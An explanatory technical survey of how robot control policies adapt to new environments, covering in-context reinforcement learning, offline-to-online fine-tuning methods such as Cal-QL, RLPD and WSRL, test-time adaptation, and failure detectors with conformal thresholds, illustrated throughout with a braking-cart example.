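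1. Run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on each of many tasks, and save everything it does from its first clumsy attempts to its last good ones.
2. Train a transformer to predict each action in these histories from the events before it. The context must span several episodes, so that it shows the algorithm improving.
3. Start a new task with an empty context. The transformer chooses actions, and their results go into the context for later choices.

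To predict the next action accurately, the transformer has to predict how the original algorithm would have improved by then. It can't learn this from recordings of experts, because an expert's behaviour doesn't improve. In a test with ten-armed bandits, a transformer trained only on expert recordings did poorly.

In the same experiment, rewards tended to come from odd-numbered arms in 95% of the training bandits and from even-numbered arms in 95% of the test bandits. Both Algorithm Distillation and RL² could learn new bandits that followed the training pattern, but Algorithm Distillation did better when the pattern was reversed. Laskin and colleagues also report that their transformer needed less experience to learn a new task than the algorithms it had imitated.

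The Decision-Pretrained Transformer uses correct answers instead of learning histories. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, gave the network a state and a set of recorded interactions from one task, and trained it to predict the best action for that state. The loss is

−log M(a* | s, D)

where M is the network's probability for the best action a*, given the state s and interactions D. In use, D can be an existing set of recordings, or it can start empty and grow as the policy acts.

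Lee and colleagues trained the network on five-armed bandits with noisy rewards. When it had to choose an arm from a fixed set of recorded trials, it did better than picking the arm with the highest average reward, and better than a pessimistic rule that marks down arms with few trials. When it collected its own data, it explored about as well as algorithms designed to explore, though it was not explicitly trained to. Early on, the data fit many possible tasks, so the network spreads its probability over several arms and tries them all.

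Under certain conditions, this is equivalent to *posterior sampling*, in which the agent draws one environment from its belief and acts as if it were the true one. The method works well over many episodes but can perform poorly in a single one. With a 70% belief that the floor is wet, the cart would brake at 0.6 m in 30% of runs and crash in 21% of all runs. Its expected return would be 0.55, against 0.67 for always braking at 1.2 m. Ghosh and colleagues make the same point about tests that last only one episode.

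Always choosing the most probable answer doesn't fully solve the problem either. When the estimated probability of a wet floor is 45%, braking at 0.6 m is more likely to be correct, but its expected return is 0.50, compared with 0.54 for braking at 1.2 m. A network trained only to predict the best action gets no information about how much each mistake reduces the return.

Both methods also need unusual data. One requires complete learning histories for many tasks, and the other requires the best action in each task. Robot demonstration datasets rarely include learning histories, and they contain the best actions only if the demonstrator acted optimally.

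### Environments outside the training family

Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of an environment whose prior probability is zero. If a cart's belief covers only wet and dry floors, and a technician fits a range finder that reads 0.2 m too long, tapping the brake won't reveal the error. The deceleration is normal, so the cart correctly identifies the floor as dry but still brakes too late.

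A learned network is less restricted because it can interpolate and sometimes extrapolate. In mazes larger than those in training, RL² improved from 180 steps in its first episode to 152 in its second. However, the second path was no longer than the first in only 71% of the large mazes, compared with 92% of the small ones. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer adapted to new reward distributions in bandits and to new goals and dynamics in simple MDPs. These tests changed the details of a familiar kind of task, so they provide little evidence about entirely new kinds. In 2026, Ni and colleagues observed that work on adaptable offline policies had relied mainly on bandit-like problems or small modifications of existing tasks, and that benchmarks rarely measured whether such policies improve with experience.

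A more specialised method can handle a change that is absent from the training data, if its designers know what form the change will take. Ada, Martius and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments*, considered sensors whose readings are wrong by an unknown amount that stays constant within an episode. This error cancels out in the difference between consecutive readings, so a network trained on recordings from accurate sensors can use these differences and the robot's actions to predict where the robot might be. For example, if a robot in a maze moves north for three steps and then hits a wall, it must have started three steps south of a wall.

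Several places may fit, so the method also forecasts the sensor error from its values in earlier episodes and looks for agreement between the two sources. Ada and colleagues report consistent improvements over other methods on standard offline tasks, with sensor errors taken from real-world time series. But recent experience helps only if it includes an event that distinguishes the possibilities. The cart's range reading falls by 0.2 m per decision whether or not the sensor is accurate, so until the cart touches the wall, the differences give no information about the error and only the forecast could help.

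### When recordings cannot tell tasks apart

RL² collects its own experience in every training environment, so it can try the same action in each and compare the results. A meta-learner trained on fixed recordings can't do this, and the recordings may not contain enough information to tell two tasks apart.

Suppose the cart has to stop at the wall in shed A and at a line 1 m from the wall in shed B. The drivers knew where to stop, so the recordings from A contain only stops at the wall, and those from B contain only stops at the line. Every recorded stop earned a high reward. The recordings fit two different tasks, but they would fit equally well if there were a single task in which stopping at either place earned a high reward.

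A network with memory can still appear to learn the difference between the sheds, because a past stop at the wall identifies shed A in every recording. If the network first stops at the wall in shed B, it gets a low reward, which never followed such a stop in training. Nothing in the data teaches it to try the line next. The designers need some runs that stop in the wrong place in each shed. If they know the reward rule, they can also calculate what each recorded run would have earned in the other shed.

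### Should offline training preserve the ability to adapt?

Standard offline methods avoid actions whose results the data leave unknown. In *Offline Model-based Adaptable Policy Learning*, Chen, Yu and colleagues instead prepare the policy for several possible results. In their example, a familiar action earns 1 point per round, and an untried one leads to a state worth either 100 points or −20. A cautious policy sticks to the familiar action, but an adaptable policy tries the other one once and repeats it only if it leads to the 100-point state.

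Their method, MAPLE, trains many models of the dynamics on the same recordings. The models tend to agree where there are plenty of data and differ elsewhere. A recurrent policy then trains in all of them and learns to recognise from recent experience which kind of model it is in. Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound on its advantage over a cautious policy:

advantage ≥ Δc − Δp − γ^(N+1) Δs

Here Δc is the return that the cautious policy gives up compared with the best possible one, Δp is the return lost while testing unknown actions, N is the maximum number of steps the tests take, and Δs is the loss from being in a worse state afterwards. Adaptation is worthwhile if the cautious policy gives up a lot of return and testing loses little. If a test can break the robot, Δs may be larger than the total gain from adapting.

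Ni and colleagues want offline training to prepare policies for later learning. They think such a policy needs memory, and that it must try uncertain but promising actions and correct itself when they fail. They would judge it by its total return over several episodes in each of many test environments, including some that differ from the training data. By this measure, a policy with a mediocre first episode could beat one that starts better but never improves.

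Ni and colleagues address the usual argument for pessimism, which is that staying close to recorded behaviour guards against inflated value estimates and suits settings where failure would be dangerous. They accept that some conservatism may still be necessary, and that overestimation becomes a central difficulty again once training is less pessimistic, but they cite recent evidence that planning over long horizons can limit it. They also address the objection that offline training need only provide a stable start for later learning. They consider this reasonable if new experience is plentiful, but not if it is scarce or expensive.

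In the cart example, the two sides are less opposed than they seem. The cart could test whether the floor is wet by braking at 0.6 m and seeing whether it crashes, which would earn 8.2 on average over ten runs. Braking at 1.2 m on the first run gives the same information safely and earns 8.3. The cart needs memory to use that result, and a policy that has not ruled out braking at 0.6 m in the meantime. The case for conservatism is much stronger where every informative action is dangerous.

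### A general model in an unfamiliar kitchen

Ni and colleagues suggest that large pre-trained models could supply the initial assumptions about unfamiliar environments, so that designers needn't build those assumptions from one set of recordings. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connected OpenAI's GPT Astra, a general vision-language model, to a Unitree G1 humanoid in a kitchen the robot had never been in. The system needed no training data from that kitchen and no further policy training.

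The robot first explores the kitchen, with Astra choosing where it goes while cameras and a laser scanner record the room. Astra then builds a simulated copy of the kitchen from these recordings, which serves as a lasting spatial memory. When a person asks for something, the model selects from a library of skills: walking to a place, picking up an object, putting it down, opening a drawer, and taking something out of a drawer. Each skill reports its result, so the model can change its plan after a failure.

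In one demonstration, the robot gathered coffee bags on the kitchen island and threw away spoiled cartons. In another, a person asked for their medicine, which was out of sight. The system used images saved during exploration to find the right drawer, and the robot opened it and handed over the medicine.

Unlike most VLAs, HomeBody can keep track of objects outside the camera's view. People can also inspect its memory, which they can't do with the activations of a recurrent network. But two demonstrations can't show how often the system succeeds, or how much of that success depends on the simulated copy. The memory mainly records where things are, so if the kitchen floor were wet, the robot would still depend on its walking controller to detect the slip and adjust.

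## Retraining the policy after deployment

A cart that adapts only through its memory has to rediscover the wet floor each time it loses that memory. If the floor will stay wet for months, its owners can change the weights instead, through online fine-tuning. For a policy that came from offline reinforcement learning, this usually works as a loop:

1. Run the current policy, with small random changes to its actions so that it also tries alternatives.
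2. Record each state, action, reward and next state.
3. Draw a batch of recorded steps from the new runs and, in many methods, from the old data too.
4. Move the value estimates towards their targets, then change the policy to favour actions with higher estimates.
5. Go back to step 1.

The first updates often make a good policy worse, even in the environment that its training data came from.

### Why performance often falls at first

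Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, traced the drop in performance of conservative Q-learning (CQL) to the scale of its value estimates. CQL is pessimistic and can estimate even the best recorded action at far below its true value. This does little harm offline if the actions are ranked correctly, because the policy only compares estimates with each other. Once the policy starts to act, it also compares them with values learned from real rewards.

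Suppose the cart is on the dry floor and chooses among three braking points. Its CQL estimates rank them correctly but are much too low. While exploring, it brakes once at 1.2 m and earns 0.31. For simplicity, let the new result replace the old estimate.

| Braking point | True return | CQL estimate | CQL after one run at 1.2 m | Calibrated estimate | Calibrated, after the same run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
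| 0.6 m | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 m | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1.2 m | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

Braking at 1.2 m now has the highest CQL estimate, so the cart switches to it and the return falls from 0.91 to 0.31. The return recovers only when exploration takes the cart back to the better braking points. Nakamoto and colleagues observed the same pattern in a simulated pick-and-place task. The success rate dropped when fine-tuning began and recovered as the estimates rose to their true range.

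Their remedy, Cal-QL, changes one line of CQL. Where CQL's penalty lowers Q(s, a) for the actions that the policy would choose, Cal-QL's penalty applies to

max(Q(s, a), V_β(s))

where V_β(s) is the return that the recorded behaviour earned from state s. Once an estimate has dropped to that level, lowering it further no longer reduces the penalty. If the recorded drivers averaged 0.61, the cart's estimate for its preferred action stays at about 0.61 or above, and a result of 0.31 can't overtake it. A result of 0.71 still can, so one run at 0.8 m would tempt the cart away from 0.6 m for a while. Calibration therefore limits the fall without ruling it out.

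Across 11 simulated tasks, fine-tuning raised CQL's average score from 42 to 71 and Cal-QL's from 44 to 90. In a task where a robot hand turns a pen, CQL fell from 55 to 13 while Cal-QL rose from 79 to 99. Performance during fine-tuning also matters if the robot is already in use. Cal-QL's average shortfall over that period was 0.22, compared with 0.41 for CQL, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible. Cal-QL helped most when the recordings had narrow coverage, because broad data tended to give CQL estimates of about the right size anyway.

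Nakamoto and colleagues did not study fine-tuning on a task other than the one in the recordings. The dry-floor drivers' average of 0.61 would be a poor reference on a wet floor, because the same braking points earn different returns there.

### What to keep from before

Cal-QL starts from the pre-trained policy and values and goes on training on the old recordings alongside new experience. Other methods keep less.

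*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) introduces RLPD, a method that reuses the recorded data but trains a new policy from random weights. Half of every training batch comes from the old data and half from new experience. To keep value estimates from growing without bound, RLPD uses layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the value network. The network's last layer then sets a limit on every estimate, even for an action unlike any in the data. RLPD also trains ten value networks, which reduces overfitting when it makes many updates for each step the robot takes.

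On 21 simulated tasks, RLPD matched or beat the best earlier methods, which had all used pre-training. Its score on a door-opening task was 2.5 times the previous best. It also beat earlier methods on three robot-hand tasks when it had only the human demonstrations, 22 of the original 500 recordings. Without layer normalisation, it made no progress in that setting. Even if storing the data works as well as training on it offline, one reason to train offline is that a policy with random weights has to make a beginner's mistakes on the real machine.

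Old data can also mislead if the environment has changed. Suppose the cart's records all come from the dry floor, where drivers braked at 0.6 m and earned 0.91. On the wet floor, braking there earns 0 and braking at 1.2 m earns 0.82. The value network doesn't receive the friction, so its estimate for 0.6 m averages old successes with new crashes. If half of each batch is old and crashes make up a share x of the new data, the estimate is

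0.91 / (1 + x)

This is below 0.82 only when x is above 0.11. As the cart learns to avoid crashing, crashes become rarer in the new data, the estimate rises again, and the cart goes back to braking at 0.6 m. RLPD's tests could not reveal this problem because the old and new data came from the same environments.

Deleting the old data causes a different problem. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, tried this in a simulated kitchen task. CQL and implicit Q-learning (IQL) dropped to almost no successes and never recovered. The training target for each new step includes the estimated value of the next action, and pessimistic training has made that estimate very low for actions outside the old data. Updates then spread the low value to earlier steps, and by the time the estimates recover, the policy has lost what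 it learned offline.

The WSRL method keeps the pre-trained policy and value function but replaces the old data with new data from a warm-up, in which the robot runs the policy unchanged for 5,000 steps. Training then continues with an ordinary online algorithm, without pessimistic value estimates. Performance still dips at first but recovers quickly. In simulation, WSRL usually learned faster or reached higher scores than methods that kept all the old data.

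Zhou and colleagues also tested WSRL on a real robot arm that had to fit a block's pegs into holes. The offline policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After 11 minutes of warm-up and 7 minutes of training, it succeeded in all 20. SERL, a robot-learning system based on RLPD, had the same recordings but no pre-trained policy, and it failed all 20 trials after 50 minutes. The difference is large, but it comes from a single task, and the recordings came from the same setup.

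WSRL would retrain the cart on the wet floor without using its dry-floor records, which are misleading there. However, if each run starts 3 m from the wall, 5,000 warm-up steps with the dry-floor policy would cause about 300 collisions.

A third option is to freeze the pre-trained policy and train a small correction on top of it. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, in *RL Token*, did this in 2026 with π0.6, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. After some training on demonstrations of the task, the VLA's weights stay fixed. An added network compresses its internal signals into a short list of numbers, the RL token. Another small network receives the token, the robot's joint readings and the actions that the VLA proposes, and outputs the actions that the robot carries out. Training minimises

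−Q(x, a) + β‖a − ã‖²

where x is the token and joint readings, ã the VLA's proposal, a the corrected action and β a constant. The correction therefore departs from the proposal only where the gain in estimated value outweighs the penalty for distance. To prevent the small network from merely copying the proposal, training hides the proposal in some of the examples.

Xu and colleagues tested four tasks that can require sub-millimetre precision: driving a screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a charger. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) explains that picking up a screwdriver may be easy, while aligning it with a tiny screw is much harder. Within minutes to a few hours of practice, the robot did the hardest part of a task up to three times as fast, and its success rate at inserting the screw rose from 20% to 65%. On some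 tasks it became faster than people controlling it remotely. The method suits a policy that is already nearly right, so it would have more trouble with the wet floor, where the proposal is wrong by 0.6 m and the penalty pulls the cart back towards that proposal.

| Method | Old recordings during fine-tuning | Policy at the start | Value estimates at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal-QL | Mixed with new data | Pre-trained | Pre-trained and calibrated |
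| RLPD | Half of each batch | Random | Random |
| WSRL | None | Pre-trained | Pre-trained |
| RL token | None | Frozen VLA with a new correction | New |

### When starting afresh does better

Starting from a pre-trained policy can be worse than starting from scratch. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2026) compared several fine-tuning methods against training a new policy online, using 14 simulated tasks and giving every method 500,000 steps of new experience. The table shows scores for four of the tasks and the overall averages, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level. "Abrupt switch" means going straight from the offline training objective to the online one.

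| Task | New policy | Abrupt switch | Cal-QL | Loss smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door opening | 58.3 | 0.3 | 19.9 | 63.4 |
| Hopper, random data | 67.2 | 55.0 | 11.9 | 77.9 |
| Walker2d, random data | 73.3 | 74.7 | 11.0 | 68.0 |
| Medium maze, diverse data | 0.0 | 21.7 | 28.0 | 94.0 |
| Overall | 39.4 | 58.2 | 48.8 | 77.6 |

In the door task, offline training produced a policy that scored 0.3, and abrupt fine-tuning never improved it, although a new policy learned to open the door without any recordings. The result for Hopper is less certain because the scores varied widely between training runs. In the mazes, starting from the offline policy worked better than starting from a new one. The mazes give a reward only at the goal, which the new policy never reached, so it had nothing to learn from.

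*Loss smoothing* moves gradually from one objective to the other:

loss = (1 − α) × offline loss + α × online loss

The weight α rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first 250,000 steps in the mazes and the first 50,000 elsewhere. Early updates preserve behaviour that the policy may still need, and after the transition the offline objective no longer constrains the policy.

The average of 77.6 probably overstates the method's performance, because Patil and colleagues chose the length of the transition using results from the same tasks. The comparison with Cal-QL is also doubtful. Their version of Cal-QL scored 0 in a medium-sized maze where Nakamoto and colleagues had reported 97, so differences in implementation must explain part of the gap. The difference between the door and maze results is more informative, because it shows that the benefit of pre-training depends on whether a new policy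 could find the reward by itself.

### Skills that fade before the policy needs them

A policy can also lose a skill during fine-tuning because the new training data doesn't include it. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated arm to complete four tasks in order: hammering in a nail, pushing an object, pulling out a peg and pushing an object around a wall. The pre-trained policy could do the last two tasks but not the first two. Early in fine-tuning, the arm kept failing to hammer in the nail, so the new data contained nothing from the later tasks, while every update changed weights that those tasks also depended on. Plain fine-tuning ended up no better than starting with random weights.

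Wołczyk and colleagues prevented this by storing states from the earlier training and adding a penalty to the loss:

E[KL(π_old(s) ‖ π(s))], with s from the stored states

KL divergence measures how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from the old ones. Penalising this divergence preserves the later skills while still allowing the policy to change at the nail. With the penalty, the arm completed all four jobs in 80% of runs.

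The same problem can start with small copying errors. In NetHack, a dungeon game with many levels, the pre-trained policy had learned to copy a rule-based program from 115 billion steps of its play. The policy scored just over 5,000 points but rarely left the first level, so fine-tuning gave it little practice on the others. Plain fine-tuning made it worse. Adding a similar penalty, applied to the states the policy was currently visiting, raised the score to over 10,000. This version of the penalty failed completely on the robot arm, because it also pulled the policy towards its old behaviour at the nail, which the pre-trained policy had never known how to hit.

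WSRL discarded its old data without this kind of damage, probably because its warm-up runs came from a policy that could already complete much of the task. Nearly all warm-up runs with Wołczyk and colleagues' arm would have ended at the nail. So whether it is safe to delete the old data depends on how far the policy gets through the task when it is first deployed.

### New behaviour, or old behaviour more often

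Reinforcement learning can improve a policy by finding new behaviour or by making the policy's rare successes more common. The difference matters in a new environment because the pre-trained policy may never produce the right behaviour there.

Researchers have debated this mainly in relation to language models. In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems in areas such as mathematics and programming. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had mostly changed the probabilities of solutions that the original models could already produce.

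The number of attempts allowed can change which of two models has the higher success rate. A model with a 2% chance of solving any given problem on each attempt has a 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4%, chance of solving it within 256 attempts. A model that always solves four-fifths of the problems and never solves the rest scores 80% however many attempts it gets. The second model is far more useful if it has to act once, but further training of the same kind would have no successes to build on in the remaining fifth.

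In a reply the same year, researchers at NVIDIA trained a model for longer on more varied problems and reported that it solved some problems the original model never solved in any number of attempts. Critics also pointed out that a model given hundreds of attempts can reach a correct final answer through faulty reasoning, which inflates the original models' scores. Yue and colleagues' finding therefore seems to depend on how long and how broadly a model trains, and is not a general limit on reinforcement learning.

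In control, Patil and colleagues' door task shows that reinforcement learning can find a skill without pre-training. Reweighting can also produce behaviour that is new in practice. If a policy takes the faster of two options half the time at each of 20 steps, it takes all 20 fast options about once in a million runs. Each fast option was already common, but training can make the whole sequence routine. Reweighting fails, however, if a necessary action has zero probability. If the cart never brakes at 1.2 m, it needs wider exploration or a human demonstration.

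### Robots that learn from their own work

Physical Intelligence trained a whole VLA on its own successes and failures in *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). The method, RECAP, takes the following steps for each task:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. People label each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes take over to correct a mistake.
2. A value network learns from all the data so far to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure.
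3. The value network scores each recorded action by whether it brought success closer than expected.
4. The VLA trains on all the actions, good and bad, with a text label that marks each as positive or negative. In use, it receives the positive label.

The score in step 3 is called the *advantage*. Suppose the network predicts 300 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 200. The robot has got 100 steps closer to finishing in 50 steps, so the advantage is +50. If the second prediction were 280, the advantage would be −30. RECAP always labels human corrections as positive. Learning from corrections resembles DAgger, but the robot also learns from the parts of a run where nobody intervened. Amin and colleagues note that corrections mainly fix large mistakes and do little for subtler qualities such as speed.

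On some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding varied laundry, RECAP more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One round of practice was often enough for a clear improvement. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. These long runs are good evidence of endurance, but they don't measure how much practice helps a robot adjust to a new place.

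Online reinforcement learning has produced large but uneven gains in simulation. *πRL* (2025) reports that it raised π₀'s success rate from 38.4% to 78.8% on ManiSkill3 and from 50.8% to 85.8% on MetaWorld, but only from 57.5% to 61.7% on CALVIN.

Retraining for each use has also become a commercial service. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) announced a test version that lets companies upload data from their own robots, fine-tune the latest models and run them over the internet. Customers collect demonstrations, train the model, test the robot, and use its failures to decide what to record next. One customer, Almond, spent four days on this before its robot could smooth the edges of parts for its own assembly. The announcement gives no success rates and describes training on new demonstrations, with no mention of rewards. But it shows that a leading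 supplier expects many customers to need data from their own machines and tasks, even with models that generalise better than earlier ones.

### What retraining requires

Reinforcement learning after deployment needs a reward. The cart could measure its final distance from the wall, but a robot folding shirts usually needs a person to judge the result. In both of Physical Intelligence's studies, people labelled each attempt. These labels determine what the robot learns, so if a labeller accepts a shirt with the collar facing down, practice will make that mistake more common.

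Someone or something must also reset the scene after each attempt. The cart must return to its start, and a robot practising with screws needs a fresh screw and an empty hole. Tasks that reset themselves, such as walking back and forth, are much easier to practise than tasks that use up materials.

The policy's mistakes during retraining have to be tolerable. A missed screw wastes a few seconds, whereas 300 collisions could destroy a cart. Human operators can take over before a serious failure, as they did for π∗0.6, but this requires them to watch the robot. Starting with a cautious policy, such as one that brakes at 1.2 m, also helps.

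Finally, the owners need to check that the robot still works in its old environments. A cart retrained on the wet floor may brake at 1.2 m everywhere, which cuts its dry-floor return from 0.91 to 0.31, and tests on the wet floor would not show this. Patil and colleagues measured a similar loss in an image-recognition network. After ordinary retraining on a new style of picture, the network classified 14% of the original test images correctly. When they kept the original images in the training mix, it classified 84% of them correctly and did slightly better on the new pictures.

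Storing separate weights for each site avoids the conflict if the robot can identify which site it is in. RECAP limits gradual damage by starting every round of training from the original pre-trained weights. Switching off the RL-token correction restores the underlying VLA.

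## Adapting without rewards, and knowing when to stop

A robot that folds shirts in someone's home usually gets no score for each shirt, so its owners can't fine-tune it with rewards. It still has a record of what its camera showed, what it did and what the camera showed next. A policy with memory can use that record to adapt if its designers trained it to. Other methods update the policy's weights from the record alone.

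### Practising a side task

Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, gave the policy a second task that needs no labels. Visual layers turn each image into a list of features, and action layers use the features to choose an action. A third set of layers receives the features of two consecutive images and guesses which action the robot took between them. The robot knows what it did, so it can always check the guess. Training minimises

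J(θₑ, θₐ) + αL(θₑ, θₛ)

where J is the reinforcement learning loss, L is the error of the guesses, α is a constant, and θₑ, θₐ and θₛ are the weights of the visual, action and guessing layers. After deployment J is unavailable, but the robot keeps reducing L with one small update per step. The action layers stay fixed, so behaviour changes only through the features they receive.

Hansen and colleagues trained a robot arm in simulation to push a cube to a target, then tested it on a real table. Adaptation raised success from 64% to 88% on a patterned cloth that also increased friction, and from 72% to 84% under moving disco lights. Each figure comes from only 25 runs. Across all their tests, adaptation improved results in 31 of 36 environments.

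The choice of side task can determine whether adaptation helps or harms. In a simulated maze, Hansen and colleagues compared two side tasks: predicting the action and predicting how far the image was rotated. The table shows average returns before and after adaptation. Random behaviour scores about −870 to −900.

| What changed in the maze | Guessing the rotation | Guessing the action |
|---|---|---|
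| Walls | −206 → −74 | −302 → −428 |
| Floor | −294 → −209 | −47 → −530 |
| Ceiling | 128 → 281 | 166 → −508 |
| Lights | −84 → 312 | 239 → −460 |

The side task probably has to depend on the same features as the main task. Finding a way through a maze requires understanding the scene, which the rotation task teaches better. A robot without rewards can't compare side tasks after deployment, so its designers have to choose a suitable one beforehand.

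Even a suitable side task may not teach the right action. On a wet floor, a tenth of a second of braking slows the cart by 0.20 m/s instead of 0.39. The cart could learn that the smaller drop also means the brake was on, and still brake at 0.6 m. The method is best suited to changes of appearance, where the old action is still right once the features are corrected. The cloth result suggests that it can also help with changes in friction, at least when the robot can correct its course as it pushes.

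### Rewarding confidence

Another approach treats the policy's own confidence as the training signal. *Tent* (2020) introduced it for image classifiers. It minimises the entropy of the predictions,

H = −Σ p log p

which is 0 when the network gives one answer all the probability. Xu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Adapted Reinforcement Learning with Action Entropy Regularization*, applied the idea to control with a method called TARL. If the actions are discrete, TARL lowers the entropy of the action probabilities. If they are continuous, it narrows the spread of the policy's output. It updates only the normalisation layers and penalises movement away from the original policy. On one simulated hopping task, it raised the return by 13.6% compared with conservative Q-learning.

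This can work if a shift has made the policy hesitant but the right action is still its favourite. If the favourite is wrong, the update makes matters worse. With two actions, let the probability of braking be p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the network's output. One step of entropy minimisation is then

z ← z + ηz p(1 − p)

with η the step size. A positive z rises and a negative z falls, so the update always strengthens the existing preference. Suppose the cart is 1.2 m from the wall on a wet floor, and its dry-floor policy gives braking a probability of 10%. One update with η = 1 lowers that to about 8%, and further updates take it towards zero.

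Entropy minimisation can make an image classifier assign almost every image to one class. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, added heavy fog to photographs from 1,000 categories. Before adaptation, the network labelled 25.5% of them "geyser", although the true share was 0.2%. After entropy minimisation, it labelled 99.3% "geyser". With moderate image noise, the initial predictions were nearly balanced and no collapse followed. *COME* (2024) found that accuracy can rise briefly before it collapses, so an early improvement does not prove that the updates are safe.

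### Relying on an old value function

*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tent was ineffective in tests of walking robots on rocky ground. The paper's own method, TEMPO, keeps and freezes the value function from training, which designers often discard. Every 128 steps, TEMPO updates the policy to choose actions with higher estimated values in recent situations, giving most weight to the situations that look worst. It also favours actions whose estimated return is *less* certain, to avoid chasing a few overconfident estimates.

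After four minutes of adaptation, a real four-legged robot with weights strapped to two of its legs improved its average score for following speed commands from 89.8 to 98.7 out of 150. In simulation, a heavy load on rocky ground cut the return from about 26 to 7.8, and TEMPO raised it to 14.6. A penalty for moving away from the original policy, similar to TARL's, removed most of the benefit of a simpler version of TEMPO. With a 4 kg weight on one leg, this version raised the return from 15.3 to 16.8 without the penalty, but only to 15.6 with the strongest penalty.

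TEMPO depends on the old value function still ranking actions correctly. The cart's dry-floor values rank braking at 0.6 m highest, with a value of 0.91, so on a wet floor they would steer the policy towards the crash.

Two other methods for VLAs guard against bad updates. VANE, from Ji, Xia and colleagues (2026), tries each update on a copy of the model while the old version controls the robot. It adopts the copy only if it better predicts what the camera shows next, although better prediction doesn't guarantee better actions. The average success rate was 3.2 percentage points higher than with similar training that lacked these safeguards.

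In *Juno* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the robot uses every attempt, including failures, to learn how the world responds to its actions, but updates its policy only on attempts that pass a check for success. This raised the average success rate on a simulated benchmark from 68.5% to 72.7%. The check for success works much like a reward, although Zhu and colleagues describe the method as free of task rewards.

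### Detecting a shift or a coming failure

If adaptation might do harm, the robot needs a way to detect when its policy is likely to fail. One signal is the distance between its current situation and the training data, usually measured on the network's internal features. Another is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. These networks, like MAPLE's dynamics models, tend to disagree where data are scarce. But five networks trained only on dry floors may all choose to brake at 0.6 m even on a wet one, so their agreement wouldn't be evidence that the floor is dry.

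A detector can also learn from recorded failures, as *SAFE* (2025) does using the internal signals of a VLA. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues trained a similar network, VLA-TuG, only on the part of each failed run before the mistake, so that it would learn the signs of a coming failure. They compared it with SAFE, with a distance measure, and with STAC, which checks whether a policy's successive action plans agree.

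The table gives the percentage of failures that each detector caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms at the start of each run would score about 20%.

| Detector | LIBERO, familiar tasks | LIBERO, new tasks | LIBERO-X, familiar tasks | LIBERO-X, new skills | Real robot, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (Mahalanobis) | 85.7 | 40.2 | 71.2 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
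| STAC | 33.8 | 36.4 | 24.6 | 21.5 | not tested |
| SAFE | 75.5 | 34.9 | 62.5 | 30.1 | 25.1 |
| VLA-TuG | 75.1 | 47.9 | 67.8 | 39.0 | 25.8 |

Distance-based detection worked best on familiar tasks but did no better than chance on new skills, where an alarm matters most. On the real robot, even the learned detectors were only slightly better than chance on new tasks.

Designers also have to decide how high a score must be to raise an alarm. *FailureSpot* (2026) and *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) set the threshold from normal runs, so that only a chosen share of them, say 5%, would exceed it. Both use *conformal prediction*, which turns past scores into a threshold with a known error rate. The error rate holds only if new runs resemble the normal runs used to set the threshold, and a new environment breaks that condition.

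Podolinsky and colleagues measured the effect by training and calibrating detectors 14 times on LIBERO-X, using ten different divisions into familiar and new tasks. A standard conformal threshold met its false-alarm target in 57% to 71% of runs on familiar tasks, but in at most 21% on new ones. Their procedure sets joint targets for false alarms and timely detections, and gives no threshold if the data can't support both. This happened in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, depending on the target. In the remaining runs, the false-alarm target held on new tasks 40% to 86% of the time.

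### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 1% of episodes are shifted, and that a detector catches 95% of them and raises false alarms in 5% of normal episodes. In 10,000 episodes, it raises 95 real alarms and 495 false ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is real is

(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16

Catching every shifted episode would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 17%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would raise it to 66%. If half of all episodes were shifted, 95% of the original detector's alarms would be real. A detector that does well in a test with many shifted episodes can therefore still raise mostly false alarms in a warehouse where they are rare.

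The problem gets worse if the detector checks many times per episode. With 20 independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, 64% of normal episodes would have at least one false alarm. Successive checks are usually correlated, which lowers that figure, so designers need to measure the false-alarm rate over whole episodes.

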